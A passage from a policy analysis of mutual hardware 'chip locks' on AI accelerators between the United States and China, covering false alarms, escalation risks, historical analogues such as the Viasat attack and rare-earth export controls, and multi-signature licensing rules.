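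The model concerns leaving an agreement, which is very different from disabling a rival's chips first. In the model, a government that discovers cheating can race at once with its own chips. If the cheating government has secretly escaped from the locks and then withholds its signature, the other government can race only with its unlocked chips. P(W|D) could then approach 1, and at the example's values the inequality would fail by a wide margin. P(doom) might also fall, because a state whose rival has dropped out can slow down and take more care. Aarne and Petrie make a similar point about their model, where a defector sure of winning could give up part of its lead to reduce the danger. A successful secret escape would therefore remove much of the fear of a reckless race, which holds the agreement together in their example.

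## False alarms and escalation beyond chips

A government can also be wrong about whether its rival has used the locks. Chips with these locks would sometimes stop because of a fault. In a crisis, their owner might mistake the fault for a first strike and retaliate, perhaps with something far more destructive than disabling the rival's chips.

### From failed chips to a decision

Suppose it is January, the Taiwan blockade is in its second week, and each country renews the other's licences daily. As before, operators send their one-time numbers at nine local time and expect licences by eleven. One morning, a large data centre in Virginia has not received its licences from Beijing by eleven. Its engineers check their equipment and send the numbers again. At noon, the chips that have been running at full speed stop. Operators at two other sites report the same problem. By two o'clock, when it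 is three in the morning in Beijing, White House officials are asking whether China has struck first.

The officials know only that the chips have stopped. The table, inferred from Petrie's licence design, shows what they could learn from American records about five possible causes.

| Possible cause | What American records would show | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A licence expired because an operator sent its numbers late | A late request | Very little |
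| A faulty update | Valid licences that the chips rejected | Whether someone planted the fault |
| A network failure | Requests with no replies | Whether Beijing received the requests |
| A third party's attack on the network or on Beijing's signing computers | Requests with no replies | Whether there was an attack, and by whom |
| A deliberate refusal to sign | Requests with no replies | Whether Beijing received the requests |

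American officials could identify a late request or a faulty update from their own records. They would find it much harder to recognise a refusal by Beijing, because a broken cable could also stop its approval from arriving, and so could many other parties, including hackers. A valid signature shows officials whose key signed a licence, but when no licence arrives, they have no signature to check.

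A treaty could require each signatory's computers to return a signed receipt for every request. Once Washington held a receipt, Beijing could no longer blame the network for losing the request. But a government planning a refusal could also withhold receipts, so American operators would need a second route, such as sending the numbers through the embassy. If neither route brought a reply, a broken cable was unlikely to be the cause, though hackers might still have disabled the signing computers. A signed stop command would leave clearer evidence, because the chip could keep a copy and the signature would show that the command came from Beijing or from someone who had stolen its key.

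If hackers did cause the failure, officials would still have to find out who they were. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that even a government that detects a cyberattack struggles to identify the attacker quickly and confidently enough to retaliate. A third country that wanted Washington and Beijing to fight might only have to interrupt the licences for a morning, which would not require stealing a signing key.

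Without better records, officials will judge an outage largely by what they already believe about Beijing's intentions. Suppose that faults stop the licences on one day in 500. In a quiet year, Washington thinks the chance that Beijing will refuse to sign on any given day is one in 10,000, so it judges an outage only about 5 per cent likely to be deliberate. During the blockade it raises that estimate to one in 50 and judges the same outage about 91 per cent likely to be deliberate, although the engineers in Virginia have found nothing new. If the true chance of a refusal is one in 500, the probability that the outage is deliberate is 50 per cent.

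Washington has about eight hours to decide. At eight that evening, nine in the morning in Beijing, Chinese operators will send in their own numbers, and their licences are due two hours later. If an American official has to approve each batch, failing to decide has the same effect as deciding to retaliate. If licences are signed automatically, the Chinese chips keep running while the officials argue.

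A shared expiry date creates a different kind of deadline, because both governments know which day all their locked chips will stop working unless they agree on a new update. If updates last 90 days and a crisis starts at a random moment, a 30-day crisis has a one in three chance of including an expiry date, and a 90-day crisis is certain to include one. As the date approached, either government could demand concessions in return for signing the update, and a technical problem with it would look like stalling. Sensible preparations would also look suspicious. If Washington moved hospital systems onto unlocked chips as a precaution, Beijing might conclude that Washington intended the talks to fail.

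### Missing a threat or acting on a false one

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) criticises MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, for a related weakness. It argues that MAIM depends on each state seeing how close its rival is to superintelligence, and that neither can see this reliably. Spies can track chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms and model designs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American ones. Intelligence agencies might also miss a breakthrough if it came too fast for them to report or happened in one of many scattered laboratories.

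A state with poor intelligence about a rival may miss a real threat. Its spies might overlook a new model design, allowing the rival to reach superintelligence unopposed. The state may also act on a false threat. In the article's hypothetical example, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and activate their sabotage plans, but China is only preparing a national cloud service. A government will act on weaker evidence the more it fears missing a real threat.

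The article predicts that this fear will reinforce itself, with each side attacking because it thinks the other is about to. Schelling thought such a spiral was possible when both sides rely on imperfect warning systems.

When governments use chip locks to deter each other from disabling chips, false alarms are a more serious problem than missed strikes. A government would almost certainly notice that its data centres had stopped, so it is unlikely to miss a first strike, but it could easily mistake a fault for one. It could also miss a rival's secret escape from the locks. If it also uses its key to block dangerous training runs, it faces MAIM's full problem of detecting a rival's progress, because licence requests would not reveal a better algorithm.

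Spying to find out what a rival intends can itself cause alarm. The quickest way for Washington to learn whether Beijing's silence was deliberate might be to break into the Chinese signing system. Chinese security staff who found the intruders could reasonably conclude that they had come for the key. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines this danger in a crisis between the United States and China, where one state could mistake the other's spying for preparation to attack and attack first.

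### How the conflict could spread

Suppose the cause in Virginia was a network failure, but at ten that evening Washington withholds the Chinese licences. Beijing never refused to sign anything, so it sees this as an American first strike and stops signing too. By the next day, a network failure has led both governments to disable chips deliberately, and each can honestly believe that the other started it.

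Cyberattacks would be a tempting next step. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* explains why governments may want to attack each other's command systems early in a crisis, especially if the damage is reversible or confined to one region. Such attacks show a willingness to take risks, are rarely visible to the outside world, and give the attacker a military advantage if the crisis gets worse. A government that had just lost its AI systems might value that advantage even more.

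Economic measures, such as sanctions or a ban on chip exports, would work more slowly and in public. A president could quietly start signing licences again the next morning, but he could not quietly drop sanctions he had announced. Companies in other countries would also have to choose sides, which would make the dispute harder for the two governments to settle.

Physical attacks might follow if one side still had many working chips and the other did not. The weaker side could try to reduce that advantage by bombing data centres, power stations or cables. Such attacks could destroy buildings and kill people, and issuing new licences would not undo that harm.

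Governments need not take these steps in order, and they can stop at any of them. But they may find it harder to stop if the first outage did more damage than the attacker intended.

### When hospitals and armed forces share chips

The nuclear policy scholar James Acton calls the growing overlap between nuclear and conventional military systems "entanglement". *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) explains that some satellites, radars and communication links serve both. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) calls an attack on such a system "incidental" when the attacker wants only to weaken the enemy's conventional operations but also damages its nuclear command.

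The victim of an incidental attack could respond with nuclear weapons because it feared losing its nuclear forces unless it used them soon, or because it took the attack for the start of a nuclear war. The United States might also worry about what Acton calls the "damage-limitation window", the time in which it could still hope to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before their launch. Acton does not think that the United States could disarm China or Russia, but American leaders might not fully understand this and might be reluctant to give up the option.

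AI data centres could create a similar problem. Suppose the chips in Virginia read scans for hospitals, check payments for banks and plan supply flights for the air force. Beijing stops signing because it wants to disrupt the flights. The lock stops a chip whatever the chip is doing, and cloud companies can move work from one chip to another, so Beijing could not spare the hospitals. Officials in Washington would see hospitals, banks and military planning fail within the same hour, which could look like the start of a much larger attack. If the chips also helped officers interpret missile warnings, the outage could raise the nuclear fears that Acton describes. This is an inference from Acton's work on satellites and radars, and it is unclear how far either country's nuclear command depends on data-centre AI.

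Washington would also influence who suffered, because it could give the air force the chips that still worked and leave hospitals with none. Beijing's attempt to delay some supply flights would then mostly hurt patients, and the American public would probably see it as an attack on hospitals. An attack on a shared network can also affect people far from the fighting, as Russia's 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat did.

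Acton's simplest remedy is to make defence officials aware of the risk. Officials who know that an attack on a shared system may have a limited aim are less likely to overreact, and those planning such an attack may reconsider. Acton also suggests putting a senior official in charge of this. For chip locks, that official would need a list, drawn up before a crisis, of the military tasks that run in the same data centres as civilian ones, though cloud companies might struggle to keep it accurate.

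### Evidence from surveys, wargames and real crises

Most evidence suggests that people respond to cyberattacks with restraint. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans how their country should respond to an attack on its infrastructure. They used nine scenarios, in which a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on a power plant caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout (Schneider 2018, *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*). When the attack killed thousands, 42 per cent supported retaliatory airstrikes after a cyberattack, 55 per cent after a conventional attack and 62 per cent after a nuclear one (Kreps and Schneider, Good Authority).

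They suggest that cyberattacks may seem less frightening because people see no bombs, and because deaths from a failed power grid or water supply come days later. Both reasons would also apply to lapsed licences. Still, 42 per cent is a lot of support for airstrikes, and the respondents were Americans in no danger who were asked about a hypothetical attack.

Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano surveyed 1,000 adults in each of three countries, the United States, Russia and Israel, about a territorial dispute between two invented nuclear powers. Some versions of the crisis began with a cyber incident, and some let respondents choose a cyber response. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019) concludes that cyber operations tend to give governments a way out of a crisis without using military force. Of the respondents who chose to escalate, 69 per cent preferred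 cyber options, according to The Washington Post. Respondents in an earlier experiment with 800 people were even more cautious. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports that about 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18 per cent wanted escalatory offensive action.

Governments have behaved similarly. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people and approved a cyberattack on Iranian computers instead. Iran did not respond with violence. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, call this "pressure release" and found no case of a state answering another state's cyberattack with armed force.

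But Healey and Jervis think this restraint depends on relatively calm relations between the great powers. They describe three ways in which it could fail:

- **Spark.** Cyber conflict keeps intensifying until one attack goes too far and causes a crisis. The central American cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 in 2018.
- **Pull out the big guns.** A crisis with other causes makes governments willing to use riskier cyberattacks.
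- **Escalation inversion.** When war seems close, the advantage of going first encourages attacks that governments would have avoided in calmer times.

Refusing to sign for a day during a trade dispute could release pressure by letting a government show anger without hurting anyone. During a blockade of Taiwan, the same refusal would come closer to an escalation inversion. Healey and Jervis also warn, drawing on Kreps and Schneider's survey, that if Americans do not take cyberattacks very seriously, a rival may decide it can get away with one.

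The wargame in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) is probably the closest experiment to mutual disablement. In it, 580 players formed 115 teams, each playing the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. Some teams could use a cyber weapon to stop the rival from launching nuclear attacks for an uncertain time. Some learned that the rival could do the same to them. Every team faced a mild crisis over a disputed region, and most then faced a severe one in which the rival had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

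| Who had the cyber weapon | Teams that used it in the mild crisis | Teams that used it in the severe crisis | Teams that used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the team | 45 per cent | 82 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Both sides | About half as many | 92 per cent | 11 per cent |

In the mild crisis, the rival's ability to respond in kind seems to have held many teams back. In the severe crisis it held back almost none, and some teams said they attacked because they were vulnerable themselves. No team without the cyberweapon used nuclear weapons. More than 30 per cent of these teams still included a similar cyberattack in their plans for the severe crisis, so players may have had too much faith in such cyberweapons.

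This suggests that the threat of retaliation with chip locks could work in a trade dispute but fail in a crisis over Taiwan. The comparison is limited, though, because players in the severe crisis were trying to prevent a nuclear attack, a much stronger motive than slowing a rival's data centres. They also did not know how long their cyber weapon would keep working, whereas a signing key normally keeps working if its owner waits. No opponent responded to their moves, so the experiment shows what teams planned to do rather than how a crisis would end.

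Some teams whose nuclear command was vulnerable gave launch authority to lower-level commanders or automated systems. If Washington had likewise automated the decision to withhold licences, the failure in Virginia could stop the Chinese chips before anyone had investigated the failure.

### What the new incident channel could do

In the spring of 2026, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship because an AI chatbot had falsely reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran, according to a CNN story that Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) relays. An intelligence analyst had used the chatbot to study the ship. Aircraft were in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and realised it was wrong.

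CNN published the story on 18 September. A week later, at the end of a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Wang thinks the near miss led to the channel, but the only evidence is the order of the dates, and neither government has linked them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

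A working channel could help a great deal with the failure in Virginia. Washington could ask whether Beijing had received the morning's requests, and Beijing could show that it was not refusing them by signing the licences and sending them by another route. During a nuclear scare, a leader has no such quick way to prove that no attack is under way. If Beijing's signing computers had failed, it could at least tell Washington before the Chinese licences came due that evening.

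The channel could not identify a hacker or make Beijing sign. A government that had deliberately refused to sign could also use it to stall, blaming a technical fault while its ships moved into position. Washington would also have to be able to reach someone in Beijing with authority over the signing key at any hour.

In late September the channel was still a concept, according to Wang. The two sides had not settled who would decide whether an incident seriously threatened national security, or whether each side could set its own threshold for reporting. The American trade representative had also kept chip export controls off the agenda. The channel was not designed for chip locks, and it is unclear whether a data centre that had run out of licences would count as an AI incident.

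## What happened when rivals could cut off each other's technology

No two states have been able to disable each other's AI chips, so evidence about how they would use that power has to come from other technologies. Hackers have switched off satellite modems, governments have withheld minerals and chips, and a Dutch company can reportedly stop the machines that make Taiwan's most advanced chips. Only the trade in minerals and chips involved two rivals that could each cut off the other.

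### Modems that failed on the first morning of a war

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe went offline. They used KA-SAT, a broadband network owned by the American company Viasat.

According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), intruders entered through a misconfigured VPN appliance, which lets staff connect to a network remotely, and reached the systems that manage customers' modems. Just after 3 a.m. GMT, modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for others to stay connected. Large numbers of modems across Europe then went offline in the 45 minutes after about 4:15, because the intruders had sent them legitimate management commands that overwrote key data in their memory. Researchers named the wiping software AcidRain, but *Reviewing the 2022 KA SAT incident and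 implications for distributed communication environments* points out that AcidRain was not the only disruption to the network that day.

The attack hit most of the active modems in Ukraine, but it affected more customers elsewhere in Europe (tens of thousands) than in Ukraine (several thousand).

Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours, but the modems took much longer. A factory reset could fully restore each one, and some recovered after an over-the-air update. Viasat decided that replacing the rest was quickest. By 30 March, five weeks on, it had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems to distributors and was still sending more. The damage was reversible in principle, but repairs were slow because replacements had to be delivered to individual customers.

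Viasat had no similar power to disable Russian communications, and it responded by repairing its network. Identifying the attacker took time, although the date made Russia an obvious suspect. EuRepoC's *Major Cyber Incident* notes that AcidRain resembled earlier malware widely attributed to Sandworm, a hacking group affiliated with Russia. By late March, American officials were blaming the Russian military, according to press reports listed in Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. One listed headline quotes a Ukrainian official on a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. The loss may have helped Russia, but it did not bring a quick victory.

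Russia's disabling of modems as it invaded Ukraine is the best available example of a government saving a remote outage for the first hours of a war. A threat to retaliate against Russian modems would hardly have deterred Moscow, which had already accepted the much larger losses an invasion would bring.

The attack on Viasat's modems would work differently against governed accelerators, which would accept only signed commands. The modems accepted commands from anyone who had reached the management network. An intruder could still keep licences from reaching the accelerators, but recovery should be faster because nobody would have to ship new hardware.

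### Chips against rare earths

In 2025 the United States and China came much closer to being able to threaten each other's industries. American companies design the leading AI chips. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some of these metals are used in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Either government can hurt the other by refusing export licences.

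It is hard to say who acted first, because each government could plausibly say that it was answering the other. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, goes back to 2022, when the United States began blocking exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In April 2025 Washington also banned exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier restrictions (*A Costly Illusion of Control*, The Cairo Review). That month China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths. Ganglani describes this as retaliation for the chip controls, but it also came two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs.

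The rare-earth licences soon threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. Washington and Beijing were each using their own export restrictions to bargain for relief from the other's. In July Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said this was part of the negotiations over rare earths.

The calm lasted about two months. At the end of September the United States extended its export controls to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists. In October China added more rare earths to its controls, along with certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China also claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*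 (2026) compares this to Washington's long-standing control of semiconductors beyond its borders.

Within weeks, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea. Trump lowered tariffs, and Xi paused the October controls, resumed soybean purchases and promised to act against fentanyl ingredients. Neither side gave up all its leverage, as the main measures in early December 2026 show.

| Measure | Imposed by | Status |
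|---|---|---|
| Controls on advanced AI chips, since 2022 | United States | In force, with some exceptions |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, 2024 | China | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | China | In force |
| Controls on affiliates of restricted companies, September 2025 | United States | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
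| Wider rare-earth controls, October 2025 | China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Licences for advanced chips going to companies in five other countries, November 2026 | United States | Issued on 16 November |

The truce was due to last a year. On 9 November 2026 both governments extended it by only two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) sets out the American part of the extension. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that China also kept its suspensions of tariffs, port fees and restrictions on certain American companies.

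A week later Washington tested the truce with a new rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because of the risk that the chips would end up in China. The rule also covered data centres that offer large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

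The two presidents nevertheless had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and a lot of hand-holding, but no settlement on chips. Although China had threatened to retaliate, it renewed a concession five days after the meeting by extending its pause on the gallium ban, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

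This supports the view that mutual hostages can restrain rivals in peacetime. Both governments had a way to make matters worse and did not use it fully. But they have made little progress since. The April 2025 licences for rare earths remain in force after 20 months, and a two-month extension gives companies little to plan around. The truce has also created deadlines much like the shared expiry date of a chip update. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, whom Ganglani quotes, thinks the leaders might negotiate right up to the January deadline.

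Export controls probably made restraint easier than chip locks would, for two reasons. They act more slowly, because blocking exports stops new deliveries while the chips and magnets that the other country already has keep working. If a carmaker has three months of magnets in stock, diplomats have three months to solve the problem. They would have less than a day if a data centre's chips needed a new licence every day. Export controls also hurt the country that imposes them, because its companies lose sales. A government that withheld a chip licence would lose no sales that day, so restraint would depend more on fear of retaliation.

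### The alleged switch in Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales to China would resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged "backdoors", meaning hidden ways to reach or control the chip. The regulator offered no technical evidence. It pointed to calls in Congress for location tracking, and said that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

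Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for controlling them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches either and should never have them, because hackers could exploit a built-in weakness.

By Nvidia's account, nobody could disable the H20. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the chip in August, especially for government work, and Nvidia asked some suppliers to pause production. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

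The suspicion did not end Chinese purchases for good. In January 2026 Washington began to consider individual applications to export the H200, a much more powerful chip in the same Hopper family. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, according to the Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was nearly 50 times its H20 sales in the same quarter a year earlier. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced without giving a reason that shipments had stopped. Begeek's *Nvidia met fin à ses ventes de puces H200 en Chine* (2026) says Beijing had already been accepting fewer and fewer of the chips.

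It is hard to know how much the alleged backdoors had to do with this. Beijing also wanted customers for Huawei, and a complaint about Nvidia was useful in trade talks. Still, the episode should worry anyone who hopes to introduce chip locks gradually through American exports. Before any law required a lock, a proposal in Congress to track chips was enough to give a Chinese regulator a public reason to distrust them.

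A treaty would be fairer because both sides would know about the lock and Beijing would have its own key, but it would not remove the suspicion. Nvidia could not easily prove that its chip contained no secret switch, and American engineers would have the same trouble proving that a chip with an agreed lock did not also contain a secret one.

### The machines in Taiwan

Some of the most important off switches may belong to a company rather than a government. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the smallest transistors on chips and cost more than €200 million each. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by TechCentral, that ASML could disable these machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Its largest customer for them is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

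The report relies on anonymous sources. They said that ASML had reassured Dutch officials that the switch would work, and that the Netherlands had simulated an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had already told CNN that an invasion would leave its factories "non-operable", though he did not mention a remote switch.

According to the same people, the machines need so much maintenance that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. ASML could therefore shut them off remotely, which is like sending a governed accelerator a stop command, or withhold parts, which is like withholding the accelerator's licence. An invader who captured the factory intact might block the remote shutoff but would still need help from the Netherlands to keep the factory running.

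Nobody is known to have used the switch against an invader, so there is no response or recovery to study. The power is also not mutual. The supplier would be disabling a friendly customer's machines to keep an enemy from using them, and it could not easily reverse this if the invader then held the building. Disabling the machines on a false alarm would be extremely expensive, since about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

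The switch can deter only an invader who wants the factories. *A Costly Illusion of Control* suggests that Beijing might act against Taiwan, when it otherwise would not have, if it thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence with chips made there. A government trying to cut off America's chips would be content for ASML to shut the machines down.

### Satellites as exposed hostages

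Military satellites are another useful comparison because they are valuable, hard to protect and mostly uncrewed, and rivals depend on them unequally. In a RAND study, *Deterrence and First-Strike Stability in Space*, Morgan (2010) asked whether these conditions would tempt a rival to attack American satellites in a crisis. The temptation was small for much of the Cold War. According to a review of the study in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, neither superpower could threaten the other's satellites except by the crude method of setting off nuclear weapons. By 2010, Morgan thought this stability might be eroding, because potential enemies understood how much American forces relied on satellites and more of them were acquiring the means to interfere.

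CNA (2025), an American research organisation, argues that uncrewed systems probably weaken deterrence in space, because attacking them may seem less serious and less likely to escalate. Much the same could be true of an attack that stops a data centre without hurting anyone inside. But that impression could be badly wrong, as the hospitals in Virginia show.

Unequal dependence weakens deterrence in space for the same reason it does with chips. But CNA notes that China's own dependence on space is growing. That should give China more reason to hold back.

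Morgan proposed deterring attacks by increasing what the attacker would lose and reducing what it would gain. A country can reduce the gain by having other ways to do what its satellites do. Similarly, it could keep a reserve of unlocked chips for essential work. Backups suit satellites better than they suit chips held as mutual hostages, because a large chip reserve would also weaken the threat of retaliation.

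A RAND study quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) warns that anti-satellite missiles are especially destabilising if an enemy could destroy them before launch, and that weapons in orbit could create "use or lose" incentives. A well-hidden signing key is safer in this respect. A separate RAND report is more cautious about first-mover advantage in space. It says the advantage depends on the kind of move, how long it lasts and how the adversary sees it, and that the subject needs more work.

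Destroying a satellite is physically very different from disabling a chip. The damage cannot be reversed, and the debris may damage other satellites. No state has opened a war by destroying another's satellites. Even in the Viasat case, the attackers seem to have targeted cheap modems on the ground and left the satellite alone.

### What a handful of cases can support

Applied to the Taiwan scenario, the Viasat attack suggests that the threat of retaliation is least reliable once a government has decided to fight. An outage is most useful in the first hours of a war, and by then the attacker has accepted far greater risks than losing some computing power. Morgan's concern about satellites supports the same conclusion. But Viasat was a single attack by a much stronger country on a weaker one, and the United States and China might be more careful with each other.

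In peacetime, the contest over rare earths looks more like bargaining than war. The two governments cut off part of each other's supplies, traded some of it back and kept the rest to bargain with at the next meeting. A signatory to a chip treaty would probably be tempted to do the same, occasionally delaying a renewal to win a concession on another issue. It is much less certain that the other side would respond as patiently while its data centres were shutting down.

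The clearest pattern is that the exposed side tries to end its dependence. China has moved towards Huawei's chips, and *A Costly Illusion of Control* expects Western countries to rebuild entire supply chains for rare earths. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) links the growth of AI projects in countries outside the dispute to Washington's unpredictability, and argues that people will find a way around any single point of control. They would probably find ways around mutual chip locks too, which would add to the temptation to use the locks while they still worked.

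This evidence is thin. Only one of the cases was mutual, only one involved a remote shutdown that certainly happened, and in none had two rivals agreed in advance to let each other disable their technology. The cases are also the ones that made the news, and a threat that works usually leaves nothing to report. For example, ASML's switch may be helping to keep China from invading Taiwan, or it may have no effect on Beijing's decisions.

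## Rules that require several states to agree before chips stop

If one government can stop its rival's chips alone, a single frightened cabinet can start an exchange that neither country wants. An obvious remedy is to require several governments to agree to a shutdown. However, requiring more signatures on a chip's licence makes a shutdown easier, because the chip needs the licence to run and any government that must sign can refuse.

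Under a k-of-n rule, a chip accepts a licence or update only if at least k of n signatories have signed it. With a 2-of-3 rule, for example, any two of the three signatures are enough.

### How a chip checks several signatures

Petrie and Aarne give the simplest method in a few lines of code. The chip stores a public number for every signatory. When an update arrives with its signatures, the chip:

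1. computes a short fingerprint of the update,
2. ignores signatures from anyone who is not on its list,
3. ignores a second signature from the same signatory, so that nobody counts twice,
4. checks each remaining signature against that signatory's public number, and
5. accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures.

Their code is for updates, but a chip could count the signatures on a licence in the same way.

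The alternative is a threshold signature, in which the signatories share one key. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) defines it as a scheme in which any group of the required size can sign, while a smaller group learns nothing about the key. A classic way of sharing a secret, named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir, uses geometry. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three states should be able to use it. The line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis at 7. Its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16, and each state gets one of these points. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point alone reveals nothing because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere.

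A real key is a very large number, and the states never assemble it. Each state uses its share of the key to compute part of a signature, and the states then combine the parts. They would also have to create the shares jointly, because a government that made the key and then divided it could keep a copy.

*TALUS* (2026) explains that existing devices can accept a threshold signature without modification. This could suit Petrie's security blocks, which have the public number built into their circuits. Each block could go on checking one signature while several states shared the key behind it. But separate signatures would probably be better in a crisis. If Beijing did not sign, operators in Virginia could see that its signature was missing, whereas a missing threshold signature would not show them who had failed to take part.

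The number of signatures could also be a problem. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 10 billion signatures a day, or about 116,000 a second. States using separate keys could each sign at their own pace, but many threshold schemes require the signers to exchange messages. The signers could batch these messages, but a slow connection between two states might still delay every licence.

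Petrie and Aarne would prefer signatures that quantum computers cannot forge, but the keys for these are harder to split among several states. ML-DSA, the main American standard for such signatures, generates a possible signature and discards it if it fails a check involving the secret key. States that hold only shares of the key must do this check together, which can take several more rounds of messages. One family of methods works in practice for rules that need up to six signatures, which should be plenty for an arrangement between two or three states. Another has no such limit, but its signatures are about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the normal size, and do not fit the standard.

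### How many refusals stop a chip

Suppose r of the n signatories refuse to sign a licence. The other n − r still sign, so the chip stops only if n − r is less than k. The smallest number of refusals that will do this is

n − k + 1

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the number of votes needed to block a new rule as n − k, where k of n signatures are needed to approve it. The correct number is n − k + 1. Under a 2-of-3 rule, for example, one refusal still leaves the two signatures needed for approval, so blocking takes two refusals.

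With n signatories, the number of signatures needed to run a chip and the number of refusals needed to stop it always add up to n + 1. Requiring one more refusal to stop a chip therefore means requiring one fewer signature to run it. The table shows every possible rule for two and three signatories.

| Rule | Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to stop | Can one state alone stop another's chips? | Can a state license its own chips alone? |
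|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | No | No |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | Yes | No |

A lock that restrains both rivals without letting either one disable the other's chips alone needs a "no" in both of the last two columns. The value of k must be at least 2 so that no state can license itself, and at most n − 1 so that no single state can stop another's chips. No value of k meets both conditions with two signatories, and only k = 2 does with three.

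### The dilemma for two states

If Washington and Beijing must both sign every licence, either can disable the other's chips by refusing. Each would normally sign for its own chips, so this is effectively the same arrangement as in the Taiwan story.

If a signature from either the United States or China is enough to keep chips running, each can license its own chips for as long as it likes, and neither can disable the other's. China could not use the lock to stop an American training run or to retaliate.

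Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep chips running, so those states would all have to agree before they could disable anyone's chips. If the United States and China held the two keys under a 1-of-2 rule, a data centre in Brazil would be quite well protected, because its operators could ask Beijing for a licence if Washington refused. The rule would still restrain everyone without a key, including a smuggler whom both governments wanted to stop, but it would not restrain the major states themselves.

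*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a compromise that gives a rival "visibility but not veto power". A small, known set of American chips would approve the licences for all the others, and Chinese monitors would watch everything going in or out of that set. The United States could license whatever it wanted, but China would know. If the United States issued more licences than it had declared chips, China would have good evidence of a hidden data centre.

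Under this compromise, anyone who sabotaged the approving chips could cut off the licences for all the rest, so the paper suggests keeping backups in highly secure places. With those backups, this may be the best rule for two states that cannot agree on a third signatory. Beijing would still have to respond to a violation by some means other than the lock.

### Two keys for a missile

Dual-key nuclear missiles are an imperfect precedent for shared control of chips, because two governments had to agree to use the missiles rather than to disable them. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles, operated by the Royal Air Force and fitted with American warheads. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead. Either government could therefore physically prevent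 a nuclear launch.

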